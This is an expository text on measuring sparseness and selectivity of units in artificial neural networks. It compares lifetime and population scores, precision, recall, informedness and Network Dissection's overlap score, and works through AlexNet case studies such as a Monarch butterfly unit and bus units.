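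A researcher can include every unit in a layer of an artificial network, but the inputs are still a sample. The number of units and the number of inputs may differ greatly, and so may the maximum kurtosis in each direction. For a layer of 4,096 units tested on 50,000 images, the maximum is 4,091 along a row and 49,995 down a column. A fair comparison of the two directions would use subsets of equal size, as Lehky and colleagues did.

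### Active features and firing frequencies

In research on sparse autoencoders, the number of features active on an input is a population measure, and how often a feature is active is a lifetime measure. Their averages are linked because both are calculated from the same non-zero cells of the table. If exactly 50 of an autoencoder's 10,000 features are active on each input, the average feature must be active on 50/10,000, or 0.5%, of inputs.

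But the same average activity can be distributed across features in different ways. At one extreme, the same 50 of 10,000 features are active on every input and the rest never are. At the other, each feature is active on one input in 200. Both cases have 50 active features per input, but in the first, no feature is selective. Fixing the number of active features per input therefore fixes population sparseness, but measuring lifetime sparseness requires knowing how often each feature is active. Li and colleagues checked T5's neurons individually because of this ambiguity.

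Population scores that use the size of responses have a further problem in ReLU networks, where, as noted earlier, the absolute size of a unit's activations means little. If E's responses were 100 times larger and its outgoing weights 100 times smaller, its lifetime score would stay at 0.07. But the Treves-Rolls score for the first image of class 1, to which all five example units respond equally, would rise from 0 to 0.98. These population scores therefore partly reflect how the network happens to divide its scale between layers. Such rescaling doesn't change a count of non-zero responses.

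### Harder problems and sparser hidden states

*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) measures sparseness only across many units on one input. It takes a language model's last hidden state, the list of numbers at the final layer for the prompt's final token, and measures how unevenly the activity is spread over its coordinates. Its main results use Hoyer sparseness, effective rank (an entropy measure), and the share of squared activity in the largest 5% or 10% of coordinates.

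Harder inputs gave sparser hidden states. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between sparseness and difficulty level exceeded 0.89 in absolute value on 500 mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty. Hidden states also became sparser when multiple-choice questions had more wrong options, when the prompt contradicted what the model had learned, and when the context was longer.

The relation is much weaker for single problems. On a larger set of mathematics problems, difficulty correlated at 0.13 with the share held by the top 10% of coordinates in a 3-billion-parameter model, and at 0.27 in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Difficulty accounts for about 2% and 7% of the variation in that share between problems. In layer 8 of the smaller model, the correlation was slightly negative. The paper describes the effect as noisy for individual examples and clear only for whole datasets.

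These results don't show that any coordinate became more selective. Suppose a hidden state has 2,048 coordinates, one of which is 20 on every input, while all the others have a magnitude of 1 on easy inputs. The state's Hoyer score on easy inputs is 0.08. If the other coordinates shrink to 0.5 on hard inputs, the score rises to 0.24, even though the dominant coordinate's response hasn't changed. Something like this could be happening in the real models, because the average magnitude of their coordinates also fell as problems became harder.

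The paper suggests that unfamiliar inputs draw on a narrower set of features. The row scores show that activity is concentrated in fewer coordinates, but not whether those are the same coordinates every time. Either a few units have large responses to every input, or the largest coordinates change from problem to problem and individual units might be quite selective. Comparing which coordinates are largest on each problem would distinguish the two cases, as would computing a lifetime score for each coordinate.

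### Both directions during delayed generalisation

*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) computes Hoyer in both directions for the same networks. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but performs well on new ones only much later. The networks have one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons and up to seven optional mechanisms inspired by the brain.

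In one task, the network has to classify noisy points from four clusters. One of its mechanisms, gain modulation, multiplies each neuron's weighted sum by a factor that depends on the current input. In networks that kept 35% of their input connections, switching gain modulation off lowered the average row score from 0.847 to 0.709, but the average column score barely changed, from 0.735 to 0.744. Generalisation hardly changed either, with networks reaching perfect accuracy on new points after an average of 3,081 steps with gain modulation and 2,966 without it. Measuring only the rows would have shown a large loss of sparseness and missed that the typical neuron's responses were about as uneven as before.

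The second task is to find the product of three particular signs in a list of 40. The average column score rises from 0.498 in the 15 slowest configurations to 0.857 in the 15 fastest, but this may reflect more silent neurons rather than greater selectivity. About 71% of the neurons never respond in the fastest configurations, compared with almost none in the slowest. If silent columns score 1, as silent rows do in the paper, the remaining neurons in the fastest configurations average (0.857 − 0.713)/0.287, or 0.50, about the same as in the slowest.

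Counting active responses supports this reading and requires no rule for silent neurons. In the fastest configurations, 11.8% of all responses are active, and they come from the 28.7% of neurons that respond at all. Those neurons are therefore active on about 41% of inputs on average. In the slowest configurations, which have far more working neurons, the average is nearly the same, at about 42%.

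The row scores in this task rise from 0.801 to 0.996. With 1,000 neurons, a score of 0.801 corresponds to about 50 equally active neurons, and 0.996 to between one and two. But about 118 neurons count as active per input in the fast networks, so silent neurons can't explain the rise. A very few of the active neurons must respond far more strongly than the rest, which means that unequal ranges produce high population sparseness here, much as they do in the monkey recordings.

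In the cluster task, by contrast, there is good evidence that individual neurons changed. Two configurations differ only in homeostasis, a mechanism that raises a neuron's threshold if it is active too often and lowers it if it is active too rarely. Adding homeostasis to gain modulation raised the average column score from 0.282 to 0.738 and the row score from 0.387 to 0.774. The networks also generalised, which they never did within the 5,000 training steps with gain modulation alone. No neurons were silent in either case, so the typical neuron's responses became more concentrated on a subset of the inputs.

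### Equal sparseness, different preferences

Even a correct lifetime score does not identify what a unit prefers. Rust and DiCarlo (2012), in *Balanced Increases in Selectivity and Tolerance Produce Constant Sparseness along the Ventral Visual Stream*, compared two stages of the macaque visual pathway, V4 and the inferotemporal cortex that follows it. Neurons in inferotemporal cortex were more selective for particular combinations of visual features and more tolerant of changes in a feature's position and size, but their average sparseness over natural images was the same as in V4. Greater selectivity reduces the number of images that activate a neuron, greater tolerance increases it, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

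The cluster task offers a similar case in an artificial network. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* also scores each neuron's preference among the four clusters, using the entropy index described earlier for class means. In networks with every mechanism except threshold modulation, cutting the input connections to 35% lowered this index from 0.726 to 0.429. The average column Hoyer score fell from 0.747 to 0.735, and the row score rose from 0.829 to 0.847. The neurons' responses stayed about as sparse by both Hoyer scores but were spread much more evenly over the four clusters.

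## Precision, recall and the unit as a detector

A sparseness score doesn't show whether the inputs that activate a unit have anything in common. To find out, a researcher can treat the unit as a detector for some class by choosing a threshold, counting every activation above it as a detection, and comparing the results with the labels.

Each input then falls into one of four cells, whose names come from experiments on perception. In *Transient feedforward communication between somatosensory and premotor cortex supports goal-directed behavior*, Ranjbar-Slamloo and Kamigaki (2026) trained mice to lick after a puff of air on the left whiskers and to hold back after a puff on the right. A lick after a left puff is a hit, and no lick is a miss. A lick after a right puff is a false alarm, and holding back is a correct rejection.

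| | Above the threshold | Not above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| In the class | Hit | Miss |
| Outside the class | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Four rates follow from these counts:

- Precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)
- False-discovery rate = false alarms / (hits + false alarms) = 1 − precision
- Recall = hits / (hits + misses)
- False-positive rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections)

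Precision and the false-discovery rate describe the inputs above the threshold. Recall describes the members of the class, and the false-positive rate describes everything else. For class 1 and a threshold of 7, three of the example units give these results:

| Unit | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | False-discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
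| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 0 | 90 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10 | 80 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

Unit B has low recall, a failure that the class selectivity index misses. Unit C's response to a second class halves its precision but raises its false-positive rate to only about 11%, because just ten of the 90 images outside class 1 are false alarms.

### The top 60 images

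In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) used precision to look for object detectors in two networks of the same design. One had learned to name objects and the other to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms. For each unit, they took the 60 images that activated it most and cut each down to the region that activated the unit. Paid online workers then named the common theme, such as "car" or "vertical lines", marked the images that didn't fit, and assigned the theme to one of six levels, from simple colours to whole scenes. Each set included three images that clearly didn't belong, to catch careless workers.

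The unit's precision is the share of images that fit the theme. Zhou and colleagues kept units above 75% (at least 46 of 60 images), and about 60% of the units in each layer passed. Not all of these were object detectors, since a theme could also be a colour or a texture. In the last convolutional stage of the scene network, 15 of the 256 units detected buildings, and 115 detected no object.

Top-60 precision uses only the 60 images that activate a unit most, so the 60th image's activation is the threshold. An ImageNet class has about 1,300 images, so recall at this threshold can't exceed 60/1,300, or about 5%. A unit with perfect top-60 precision might respond strongly to the rest of the class or not at all, and it might respond nearly as strongly to thousands of images from other classes. Gale and colleagues found AlexNet units with high top-60 precision and very low recall.

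The workers also chose the theme after seeing the images, which raises precision for the same reason that picking the best class raises the class selectivity index. Letting workers choose any theme also makes recall hard to measure, because nobody has labelled every image in a large dataset for "vertical lines". Zhou and colleagues partly solved this by matching the workers' object names to the labels of 8,220 fully annotated scenes, which let them plot precision against recall for individual units. They describe the performance of many units as very high.

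Gale and colleagues replaced the workers with ImageNet's labels and measured the share of the top 60 images that belonged to the most common class. This is cheaper, but it can give a very different score. A unit that responds to wheels would score high with human judges but low with class labels, because its top images would include cars, bicycles and unicycles.

Using a fixed number of images also limits the score of any class with fewer members than that number. Martin (2021) points out in *Selectivity in Neural Networks* that a class with only 50 members can't score above 50/60, or 0.83. In the 100-image example set, even unit A would score only 10/60, or 0.17. Martin therefore takes as many top images as the class has members, or only the active ones if there are fewer. A and E then score 1 and D scores 0.10. C has 20 images tied for ten places, so its score depends on how the program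 breaks ties, and averages 0.50. B still scores 1, because its only active image belongs to class 1.

### Complete separation

A unit passes the strictest test if every member of the class activates it more than any non-member does. Such a unit is called localist, a term for a code in which a single unit stands for a single thing. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues turned the test into a number by subtracting the highest activation outside the class from the lowest activation inside it, first in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014) and then in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information* (2015).

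Their network had 200 hidden units and learned to repeat lists of three-letter words. One unit had an activation near 1 for words containing the letter K and near 0 for all others, and its gap was 0.73. A total of 33 units had a gap larger than 0.1 in either direction, including four that were less active for their letter than for any other. At a stricter cut-off of 0.5, the network had selective units for 14 of the 30 letters. According to Martin, studies from this laboratory have used cut-offs of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, so their counts of localist units aren't comparable.

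A large gap doesn't mean that the network depends on the unit. When Bowers and colleagues removed a unit with a gap of 0.99 for the letter "i", the network still recalled every word containing that letter. When they removed another "i" unit, with a gap of only 0.42, it failed on all of them.

Martin compared the tests on 9,547 units from 78 small networks trained to classify iris species, handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothes (Fashion).

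| Dataset | Units | Precision above 0.75 | Complete separation | Gap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4,194 | 97% | 67% | 2% |
| MNIST | 3,529 | 40% | 0.2% | 0 |
| Fashion | 1,824 | 32% | 0.3% | 0 |

Counting "detectors" among the MNIST units gives 1,403 with the first criterion and six with the second. The figures for irises are high partly because the test is easier, with three classes instead of ten and only 150 flowers.

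A unit is more likely to fail on a larger test set because a single image, which may simply be mislabelled, can make it fail. Suppose each image has a one-in-100,000 chance of landing on the wrong side of the best threshold. With 100 images, the unit has a 99.9% chance of passing. With the 721,536 images that Gale and colleagues used, the chance is below 0.1%.

### Measures that allow some errors

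Recall at perfect precision is less strict. It sets the threshold just above the unit's highest activation for a non-member and gives the share of the class that lies above it. A localist unit scores 1, and a unit that responds most strongly to a non-member scores 0.

A single image from outside the class can still determine a unit's recall at perfect precision. Suppose a class has 100 members, and the images that activate the unit most are eight members, then one outsider, then 60 more members, then a long run of outsiders. Recall at perfect precision is 0.08. Recall at 95% precision uses the lowest threshold at which at least 95% of the images above it belong to the class. Here 68 of the top 69 images do, so recall at 95% precision is 0.68.

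Neither measure gives any credit for a unit like C, whose active images are only half from one class. Maximum informedness does, because it weighs recall against the false-positive rate:

informedness = recall − false-positive rate

The measure is 0 if members and non-members of a class are equally likely to exceed the threshold, and 1 if the threshold separates them completely. The researcher calculates it for every class and every threshold and keeps the highest value.

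Martin proposed this measure for network units because it gives low scores to units that rarely respond. Like unit B, one unit in an MNIST network was active for only one image. Its class selectivity index and precision were both 1, but its maximum informedness was 0.0009.

But the best threshold can be very low. For one unit in a clothes network, it was 1% of the unit's highest activation. Every member of the chosen class exceeded it, but so did 26% of the other images, giving a score of 0.74. If the ten classes were about equally common, only about 30% of the images above the threshold belonged to the class, and few people would call the unit a detector after looking at what activates it.

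Maximum informedness and recall at a fixed precision each describe performance at one threshold, which has to be found by searching. The area under the ROC curve uses every threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls from the highest activation to the lowest, and maximum informedness is its greatest height above the diagonal. As in the concept study described earlier, the area is the chance that a random member activates the unit more than a random non-member, with ties counting as half. For a unit with only two response levels, the area equals (1 + maximum informedness)/2. Average precision also uses the whole ranking, and researchers have applied it to neurons in language models.

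The table gives the scores for class 1. The localist gap is given as a fraction of the unit's highest activation and is set to 0 when there is no complete separation.

| Measure | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localist gap | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Recall at perfect precision | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Recall at 95% precision | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Maximum informedness | 1 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0 | 1 |
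| Area under the ROC curve | 1 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 1 |

Only the gap distinguishes E from A. The other measures depend on the order of the responses, not their size, so a constant floor does not affect them.

Statistical tests are a poor substitute for these measures. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* calls a network unit face-selective if it responds more to faces than to each other category, with a t-value above 7 in every comparison. Testing each category separately helps guard against units like C. But with 288 images in each of two categories, a t-value of 7 corresponds to a d-prime of only 0.58. If the responses are normally distributed, the area under the curve is then 0.66, so a random image from the other category activates the unit more than a random face about a third of the time. With ten times as many images, the same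 t-value would correspond to an area of 0.55.

### Network Dissection's overlap score

All these measures treat an image as a single input, but a convolutional unit also responds more strongly to some parts of an image than to others. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compare the location of a unit's activity with the location of a concept. They use a collection of images called Broden, in which people or programs have labelled objects, parts, materials and colours pixel by pixel. (Textures and scenes have labels for whole images.) The method has four steps:

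1. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
3. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled by the number that are either marked or labelled, adding up both numbers over the dataset first.
4. Give the unit the concept with the highest score, and call it a detector if the score exceeds 0.04.

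This score is the intersection over union, or IoU. In terms of the detection table, with pixels in place of images,

IoU = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1

Suppose a concept covers 100 pixels and a unit marks 50, of which 30 lie on the concept. Precision is 0.60, recall is 0.30 and the IoU is 30/120, or 0.25. The IoU can't exceed either precision or recall, so a unit needs both to score well.

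A unit can pass the cut-off of 0.04 with precision and recall of only 8% each. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the cut-off is surprisingly low and unexplained, and that even so, only a small fraction of units pass in the network that scored best. Bau and colleagues had already said that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the order in which networks rank. That supports using the counts to compare networks, but not calling any particular unit a detector.

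Low scores are partly a result of the method, which has each unit mark only about 0.5% of the pixels. If a concept covers more than about 12.5% of them, no unit can reach a score of 0.04, even if every pixel it marks lies on the concept.

Even so, there is evidence that the scores are meaningful. Bau and colleagues asked raters whether the method's labels described the regions that activated each unit. They included only units that people had already found interpretable. In the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels, compared with 91% of labels written by humans. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. When Bau and colleagues replaced the last convolutional layer's units with random mixtures of them, which preserve all the information in the layer, the number of different concepts detected fell by 80%. The matches therefore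 depend on using the individual units rather than arbitrary combinations of them.

A unit can have low pixel overlap with a concept and still detect it fairly well in whole images. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) describe a unit in a scene classifier with an IoU of only 0.09 for aeroplanes, using a threshold that marks 1% of positions instead of 0.5%. On ImageNet photographs, a single cut-off on the unit's peak activation separated aeroplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of non-members correctly rejected, so this corresponds to an informedness of 0.71.

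The reverse also happens. Gale and colleagues took units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors and tested them on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of them of buses. In GoogLeNet, another image classifier, the unit with the highest IoU for buses (0.11) had no buses among its top 100 images, while a unit with an IoU of 0.08 had 58. The photographs differ from those in Broden, and some with other labels may contain a bus, but neither is likely to explain why the first unit had no buses in its top 100.

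### The base rate

The bus test was hard because only 0.3% of the photographs showed buses, and precision falls as a class gets rarer, even if the unit responds to members and non-members exactly as before. Suppose a unit has a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 at some threshold. In a test set of 10,000 images, half of them in the class, it has 4,500 hits and 500 false alarms, so its precision is 0.90. If only 100 of the images belong to the class, it has 90 hits and 990 false alarms, so its precision is 90/1,080, or 0.08.

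| Base rate | Precision | IoU | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| 0.1% | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.80 |

With b for the base rate, the general rule is

precision / (1 − precision) = [b / (1 − b)] × (recall / false-positive rate)

At a base rate of 1%, this unit would need a false-positive rate of about 0.001, rather than 0.1, to keep a precision of 0.90.

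The aeroplane unit has a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, but aeroplanes make up only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If the unit is equally accurate on images with and without aeroplanes, only about 1.2% of the ImageNet images that activate it above its cut-off show aeroplanes.

The effect also makes it important to distinguish the false-positive rate from the false-discovery rate. Gale and colleagues report a "false alarm rate" above 99% for an AlexNet unit with a maximum informedness of 0.91. Their explanation makes clear that they mean the false-discovery rate, since the unit's false-positive rate is at most 0.09. But even the false-discovery rate should be no more than about 98%, given the 1,241 butterflies in the unit's preferred class and the 721,536 images in the test. Most images above the threshold are still not butterflies, mainly because butterflies are so rare in the test set.

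Informedness avoids this problem, but when there are many classes it, like the class selectivity index, changes little if a unit also responds to a few extra classes. If the example set grew to 1,000 classes of equal size and C still responded only to the first two, its informedness would rise from 0.89 to 0.999, while its precision would stay at 0.50.

Taking the maximum over classes and thresholds also biases the score upward by chance. If a unit's responses are unrelated to the 1,000 classes and contain no ties, its maximum informedness will be about 0.27 with 50 images per class and about 0.06 with 1,000 images per class. Shuffling the labels can reveal this bias, as it does for the class selectivity index.

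### Comparing results across test sets

Recall, the false-positive rate and informedness at a fixed activation threshold can be compared across test sets with different base rates, as can the area under the ROC curve. Martin reports that the area was unreliable when classes differed in size. The area doesn't depend on the base rate, so the cause is more likely noise in estimates from small classes than the imbalance itself. Maximum informedness can also be compared if the classes are large enough to make its chance bias negligible.

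These comparisons assume that the test sets contain the same kinds of images. Adding 1,000 blank images to a test set would lower most units' false-positive rates without making any unit better at distinguishing wolves from huskies.

Precision, the false-discovery rate, recall at 95% precision, average precision and IoU all change with the base rate, so they are comparable only between test sets with the same base rate, as when Bau and colleagues run different networks on the same Broden images. Top-60 precision also depends on the number of images, since a larger collection has more candidates for the same 60 places. Localist selectivity and recall at perfect precision depend on the most extreme images, so they tend to fall as the test set grows, even if the base rate stays the same.

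If a paper gives recall and the false-positive rate at a stated threshold, readers can calculate the precision for any base rate. They can't calculate recall or the false-positive rate from precision alone.

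## AlexNet's units under several measures at once

Researchers using different measures had reached conflicting conclusions about selective units. Bowers and colleagues compared some units in recurrent networks to "grandmother cells", hypothetical brain cells that each respond to a single person or thing. Zhou and colleagues found object detectors in image classifiers, while Morcos and colleagues found that a network didn't depend especially heavily on its most selective units. These studies also used different networks and tasks, so nobody could tell how much of the conflict came from the measures. Gale and colleagues therefore applied many measures to the same units of one network, AlexNet.

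They tested AlexNet's last three hidden layers: conv5, with 256 feature maps, and fc6 and fc7, with 4,096 units each. To save time, they randomly sampled 233 units from conv5, 2,738 from fc6 and 2,239 from fc7. The test images were the 721,536 training photographs that AlexNet classified correctly. Leaving out the misclassified images probably raises most scores, because the network confuses those images with other classes. Unusually difficult images are therefore unlikely to explain low scores.

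### From 1,487 selective units to none

In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units (66%) had a CSI above 0.9, but only 14 (0.6%) had a top-60 precision above 0.9. No unit in any of the three layers was localist. The highest recall at perfect precision was 0.08, for a unit in fc7 that responds to Monarch butterflies. This unit had a CSI of 0.9 and a precision of 0.97, yet one non-Monarch image activated it more strongly than 92% of the Monarch images did.

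*Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, gives the averages for each layer. It measures precision over the top 100 images instead of the top 60.

| Layer | CSI, best class | CSI, second-best class | Top-100 precision | Recall at perfect precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 9.6% | below 0.25% |
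| fc6 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 12.1% | below 0.25% |
| fc7 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 15.4% | below 0.25% |

All three measures rose towards the output, though their levels differed. They can also give different preferred classes for the same unit. One fc7 unit has its highest CSI for maypoles, with chainsaws close behind, but the most common class among its top 100 images is orangutans, with only 14 images.

Gale and colleagues suggest that AlexNet has no localist units because it handles one image at a time and so doesn't need them. A recurrent network that memorises a list of words has to hold several words in the same units at once. If each word is a pattern spread over many units, the patterns can blend and become ambiguous. A separate unit for each letter or word would prevent this. They add that the real reason might instead be size, since the recurrent networks were much smaller than AlexNet.

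Later evidence counts against the first explanation. Martin, who co-wrote the AlexNet study, tried to replicate the recurrent-network result for a doctoral thesis at Bristol. The new networks learned to recall lists without developing any localist units, and longer lists didn't make the units more selective.

### The Monarch butterfly unit

The main example in both versions of the study is fc6.1199, unit 1199 in layer fc6. Its CSI is 0.92, and 59 of the 60 images that activate it most show Monarch butterflies. Its precision is therefore 0.98, above the 0.75 that Zhou and colleagues required of a detector.

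But the test set contains 1,241 Monarch images, so those 59 are only 5% of the class. The rest are spread over the unit's whole range, from 0 to 95, and the class mean is 39.2. The unit's activation is exactly zero for 72 Monarch images (5.8%).

The CSI is also misleading. A score of 0.92 means that the average Monarch image activates the unit 24 times as strongly as the average image of something else, which puts the average activation for other images at about 1.6. But there are 580 other images for every Monarch image, so the other images together supply about 96% of the unit's total activation.

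Even so, Monarchs clearly activate the unit more than other images do. It responds to 94% of them but only about 17% of other images. When it responds, its average activation is about 42 for a Monarch and 10 for anything else.

Gale and colleagues (2019) judge the unit more harshly. They argue that it doesn't respond strongly to most Monarchs, and note that by far the most common activation for a Monarch image is 0. The most common value is weak evidence here because positive activations hardly ever coincide exactly, so it can be 0 for a ReLU unit that responds to nearly every image in the class.

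Monarchs are also an unusually favourable case. The unit with the highest recall at perfect precision and the unit with the highest maximum informedness (0.91) both respond to Monarchs too. AlexNet classifies about 95% of its Monarch training images correctly, so this is one of its easier classes. Martin found selectivity was consistently higher on easier tasks. Most other classes probably have no hidden unit that separates them this well.

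### A false-alarm rate above 99%

For fc6.1199, Gale and colleagues report a maximum informedness of 0.82 and, at the same threshold, a false-alarm rate above 99%. As with the unit that scored 0.91, the second figure has to be a false-discovery rate, although their methods section defines the false-alarm rate as the false-positive rate. The results section also reports a false-alarm rate of 0.02 for the top 60 images, which is one wrong image out of 60. Martin reads the 99% as a false-discovery rate too. The peer-reviewed manuscript still uses the term in both senses.

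Even as a false-discovery rate, the figure is slightly too high. The published numbers set a limit:

1. Since 72 of the 1,241 Monarch images have an activation of zero, recall at any useful threshold is at most 1,169/1,241, or 0.942.
2. An informedness of 0.82 then means that the false-positive rate is at most 0.942 − 0.82, or about 0.12.
3. That is at most about 87,900 of the 720,295 other images.
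4. The false-discovery rate is therefore at most 87,900/(87,900 + 1,169), or 98.7%.

A possible explanation is that the calculation included every image that activates the unit at all. Of those 121,586 images, 99.04% are not Monarchs.

| Threshold | Monarchs above | Other images above | Recall | False-positive rate | Informedness | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any activation | 1,169 | 120,417 | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.010 |
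| Best informedness | at most 1,169 | at most 87,900 | at most 0.94 | at most 0.12 | 0.82 | at least 0.013 |
| Top 60 images | 59 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.000001 | 0.05 | 0.98 |

The small difference between 98.7% and 99% matters much less than the base rate. Only 0.17% of the test images show Monarchs. With equal numbers of Monarchs and other images, precision at the best threshold would be at least 0.942/(0.942 + 0.122), or about 0.89. At most about one detection in nine would then be wrong, even though the unit's threshold and its response to each image were unchanged.

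Choosing the threshold to maximize informedness also raises the false-discovery rate. Lowering the threshold to include one more Monarch raises recall by 1/1,241, while each extra image of something else raises the false-positive rate by only 1/720,295. Informedness therefore keeps improving as long as each additional Monarch brings in fewer than 580 other images, so the chosen threshold lets in many false positives.

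Gale and colleagues also found that no unit had a false-alarm rate below 96% at its best threshold. An average class in this test set has about 720 images, so a unit that detected all of them would have a false-discovery rate of 96% even if it responded to only 2.4% of the other images.

CSI and top-60 precision overstate this unit's selectivity, whatever the exact false-discovery rate. But the unit distinguishes Monarchs from other images much better than the 99% figure suggests. At its best threshold, it misses 6% to 18% of Monarchs and wrongly responds to at most 12% of other images. It would still be nearly useless at that threshold for finding Monarchs in a large photo collection, because so few of the photos would show them.

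### Output units as a yardstick

The best recall at perfect precision in the hidden layers, 0.08, seems very low, and Gale and colleagues say that the term "object detector" suggests something better. Their 2019 paper offers a useful comparison by applying the same measure, which it calls top-class selectivity, to AlexNet's output layer, fc8. Each of the 1,000 units in fc8 stands for one class and is trained to respond to it.

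These output units averaged only about 5%. One of the best, the unit for goldfinches, scored 8.4%. On images that AlexNet had classified correctly, the best hidden unit therefore did better than the average unit trained to detect a class.

The output units score so low because recall at perfect precision compares one unit's responses to all the images, which form a column of the response matrix. AlexNet instead classifies an image by comparing the responses of all 1,000 output units to that image, which form a row. A sharp photograph of another small yellow bird might activate the goldfinch unit more than a blurry goldfinch does, but AlexNet can still classify both correctly if each image activates the unit for its own class more than any other unit.

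AlexNet's final step, softmax, makes each unit's value depend on all 1,000 outputs for an image. It exponentiates the outputs and divides each by their sum, giving probabilities that add up to 1. If AlexNet correctly classifies an image of something else, goldfinch can't be the most probable class, so its probability is below 0.5. Any goldfinch image with a goldfinch probability above 0.5 therefore ranks above every correctly classified image from the other classes. After softmax, the average recall at perfect precision rose from about 5% to about 80%, and the goldfinch unit's rose to 95.2%.

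Even then, the paper reports in one place that 10% of units were localist and in another that none were. Gale and colleagues accept that the localist test is too strict and that recall at perfect precision is too narrow, since almost all goldfinch images activated the goldfinch unit more than most other images did. They called for better measures, and the 2020 version added maximum informedness.

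### Asking people what a unit responds to

Another way to study a unit is to generate images that activate it strongly, a method called activation maximisation. Gale and colleagues used a second network that generates realistic images, and adjusted its input in 200 steps until the image activated the unit strongly. Adjusting the pixels directly tends to produce noise that people can't interpret. They made 100 images for each unit and arranged them in a grid.

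They then showed the grids to 333 paid volunteers, with five or six judging each unit. The volunteers said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, named it. Examples beforehand taught them to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture. In the table, a unit counts as consistent if at least 80% of its judges answered "yes". The last two columns cover only the consistent units.

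| Layer | Units | "Yes" answers | Consistent units | Name fits the most activating image | Name fits the class with the highest CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 256 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% | 0% |
| fc6 | 2,048 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% | 18.9% |
| fc8 (output) | 995 | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% | 94.6% |

Fewer than 5% of the hidden units consistently looked like an object to the judges, but this is more than chance would produce. If each judge had answered "yes" at random 21% of the time, fewer than 1% of units would have reached the cut-off.

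The output layer again shows that the test is strict, since about 41% of its units failed even though each represents a specific class. If the test misses hidden object units at the same rate, the true share of object units in the hidden layers would be about 5–7%, which is still low.

People's answers seldom matched the class with the highest CSI. For one unit in conv5, everyone saw an object and the common answer was "dogs". The photograph that activated the unit most showed a flat-coated retriever, but its CSI was highest for monitors. Answers were also matched generously, with "beer", "glass" and "drink" counted as the same answer for one unit. The conv5 percentages come from only 11 units, so the 34.1% is very uncertain.

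Gale and colleagues conclude that an interpretable image doesn't imply high selectivity and that few hidden units are interpretable. The second conclusion is less well supported, because the volunteers had to reject shared colours, shapes and textures. A clear "stripes" unit would not have counted as interpretable. The study shows that few hidden units look like objects, but not how many have some other recognisable theme.

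### Bus units in GoogLeNet and VGG-16

AlexNet dates from 2012, so Gale and colleagues also examined units from two later image classifiers, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. They took the unit with the highest Network Dissection score for buses from each of three trained networks, rather than surveying whole layers as before. Two of the networks had learned to recognise scenes, such as kitchens and forests, from the Places-365 image collection. Buses were convenient because ImageNet has three classes of them: school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses.

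| Network | Training images | Mean for buses | Mean for other images | CSI | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0.52 | 0 |
| GoogLeNet | Places-365 | 41.0 | 11.8 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| VGG-16 | Places-365 | 157.6 | 15.2 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

None of the three reached a precision of 0.75. The GoogLeNet unit trained on ImageNet, described earlier, scores 0 even though images of buses activate it, on average, about three times as strongly as other images do.

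The verdict on the two scene-trained networks again seems too harsh. Buses made up only 0.3% of the test images, so a unit whose response was unrelated to buses would have a precision of about 0.003. The precision of the scene-trained GoogLeNet unit is about 90 times that, and the VGG-16 unit's is nearly 180 times. The label "bus" is therefore not arbitrary, though "bus detector" may be too strong a name for these units.

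Gale and colleagues say that the bus units are no more selective than those in AlexNet, but the comparison is uneven. The AlexNet examples were the best of 5,210 units, each measured on the class, out of 1,000, that gave it the highest score, while the bus units were measured on buses.

### What counts as an object detector

Gale and colleagues conclude that deep convolutional networks trained to classify images do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. They recommend judging units by measures such as recall and informedness instead of CSI or top-60 precision. But they concede that what counts as an "object detector" is "a terminological point". The strictest standard would require a localist unit. A milder standard, which they consider reasonable, requires a threshold at which the unit has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms.

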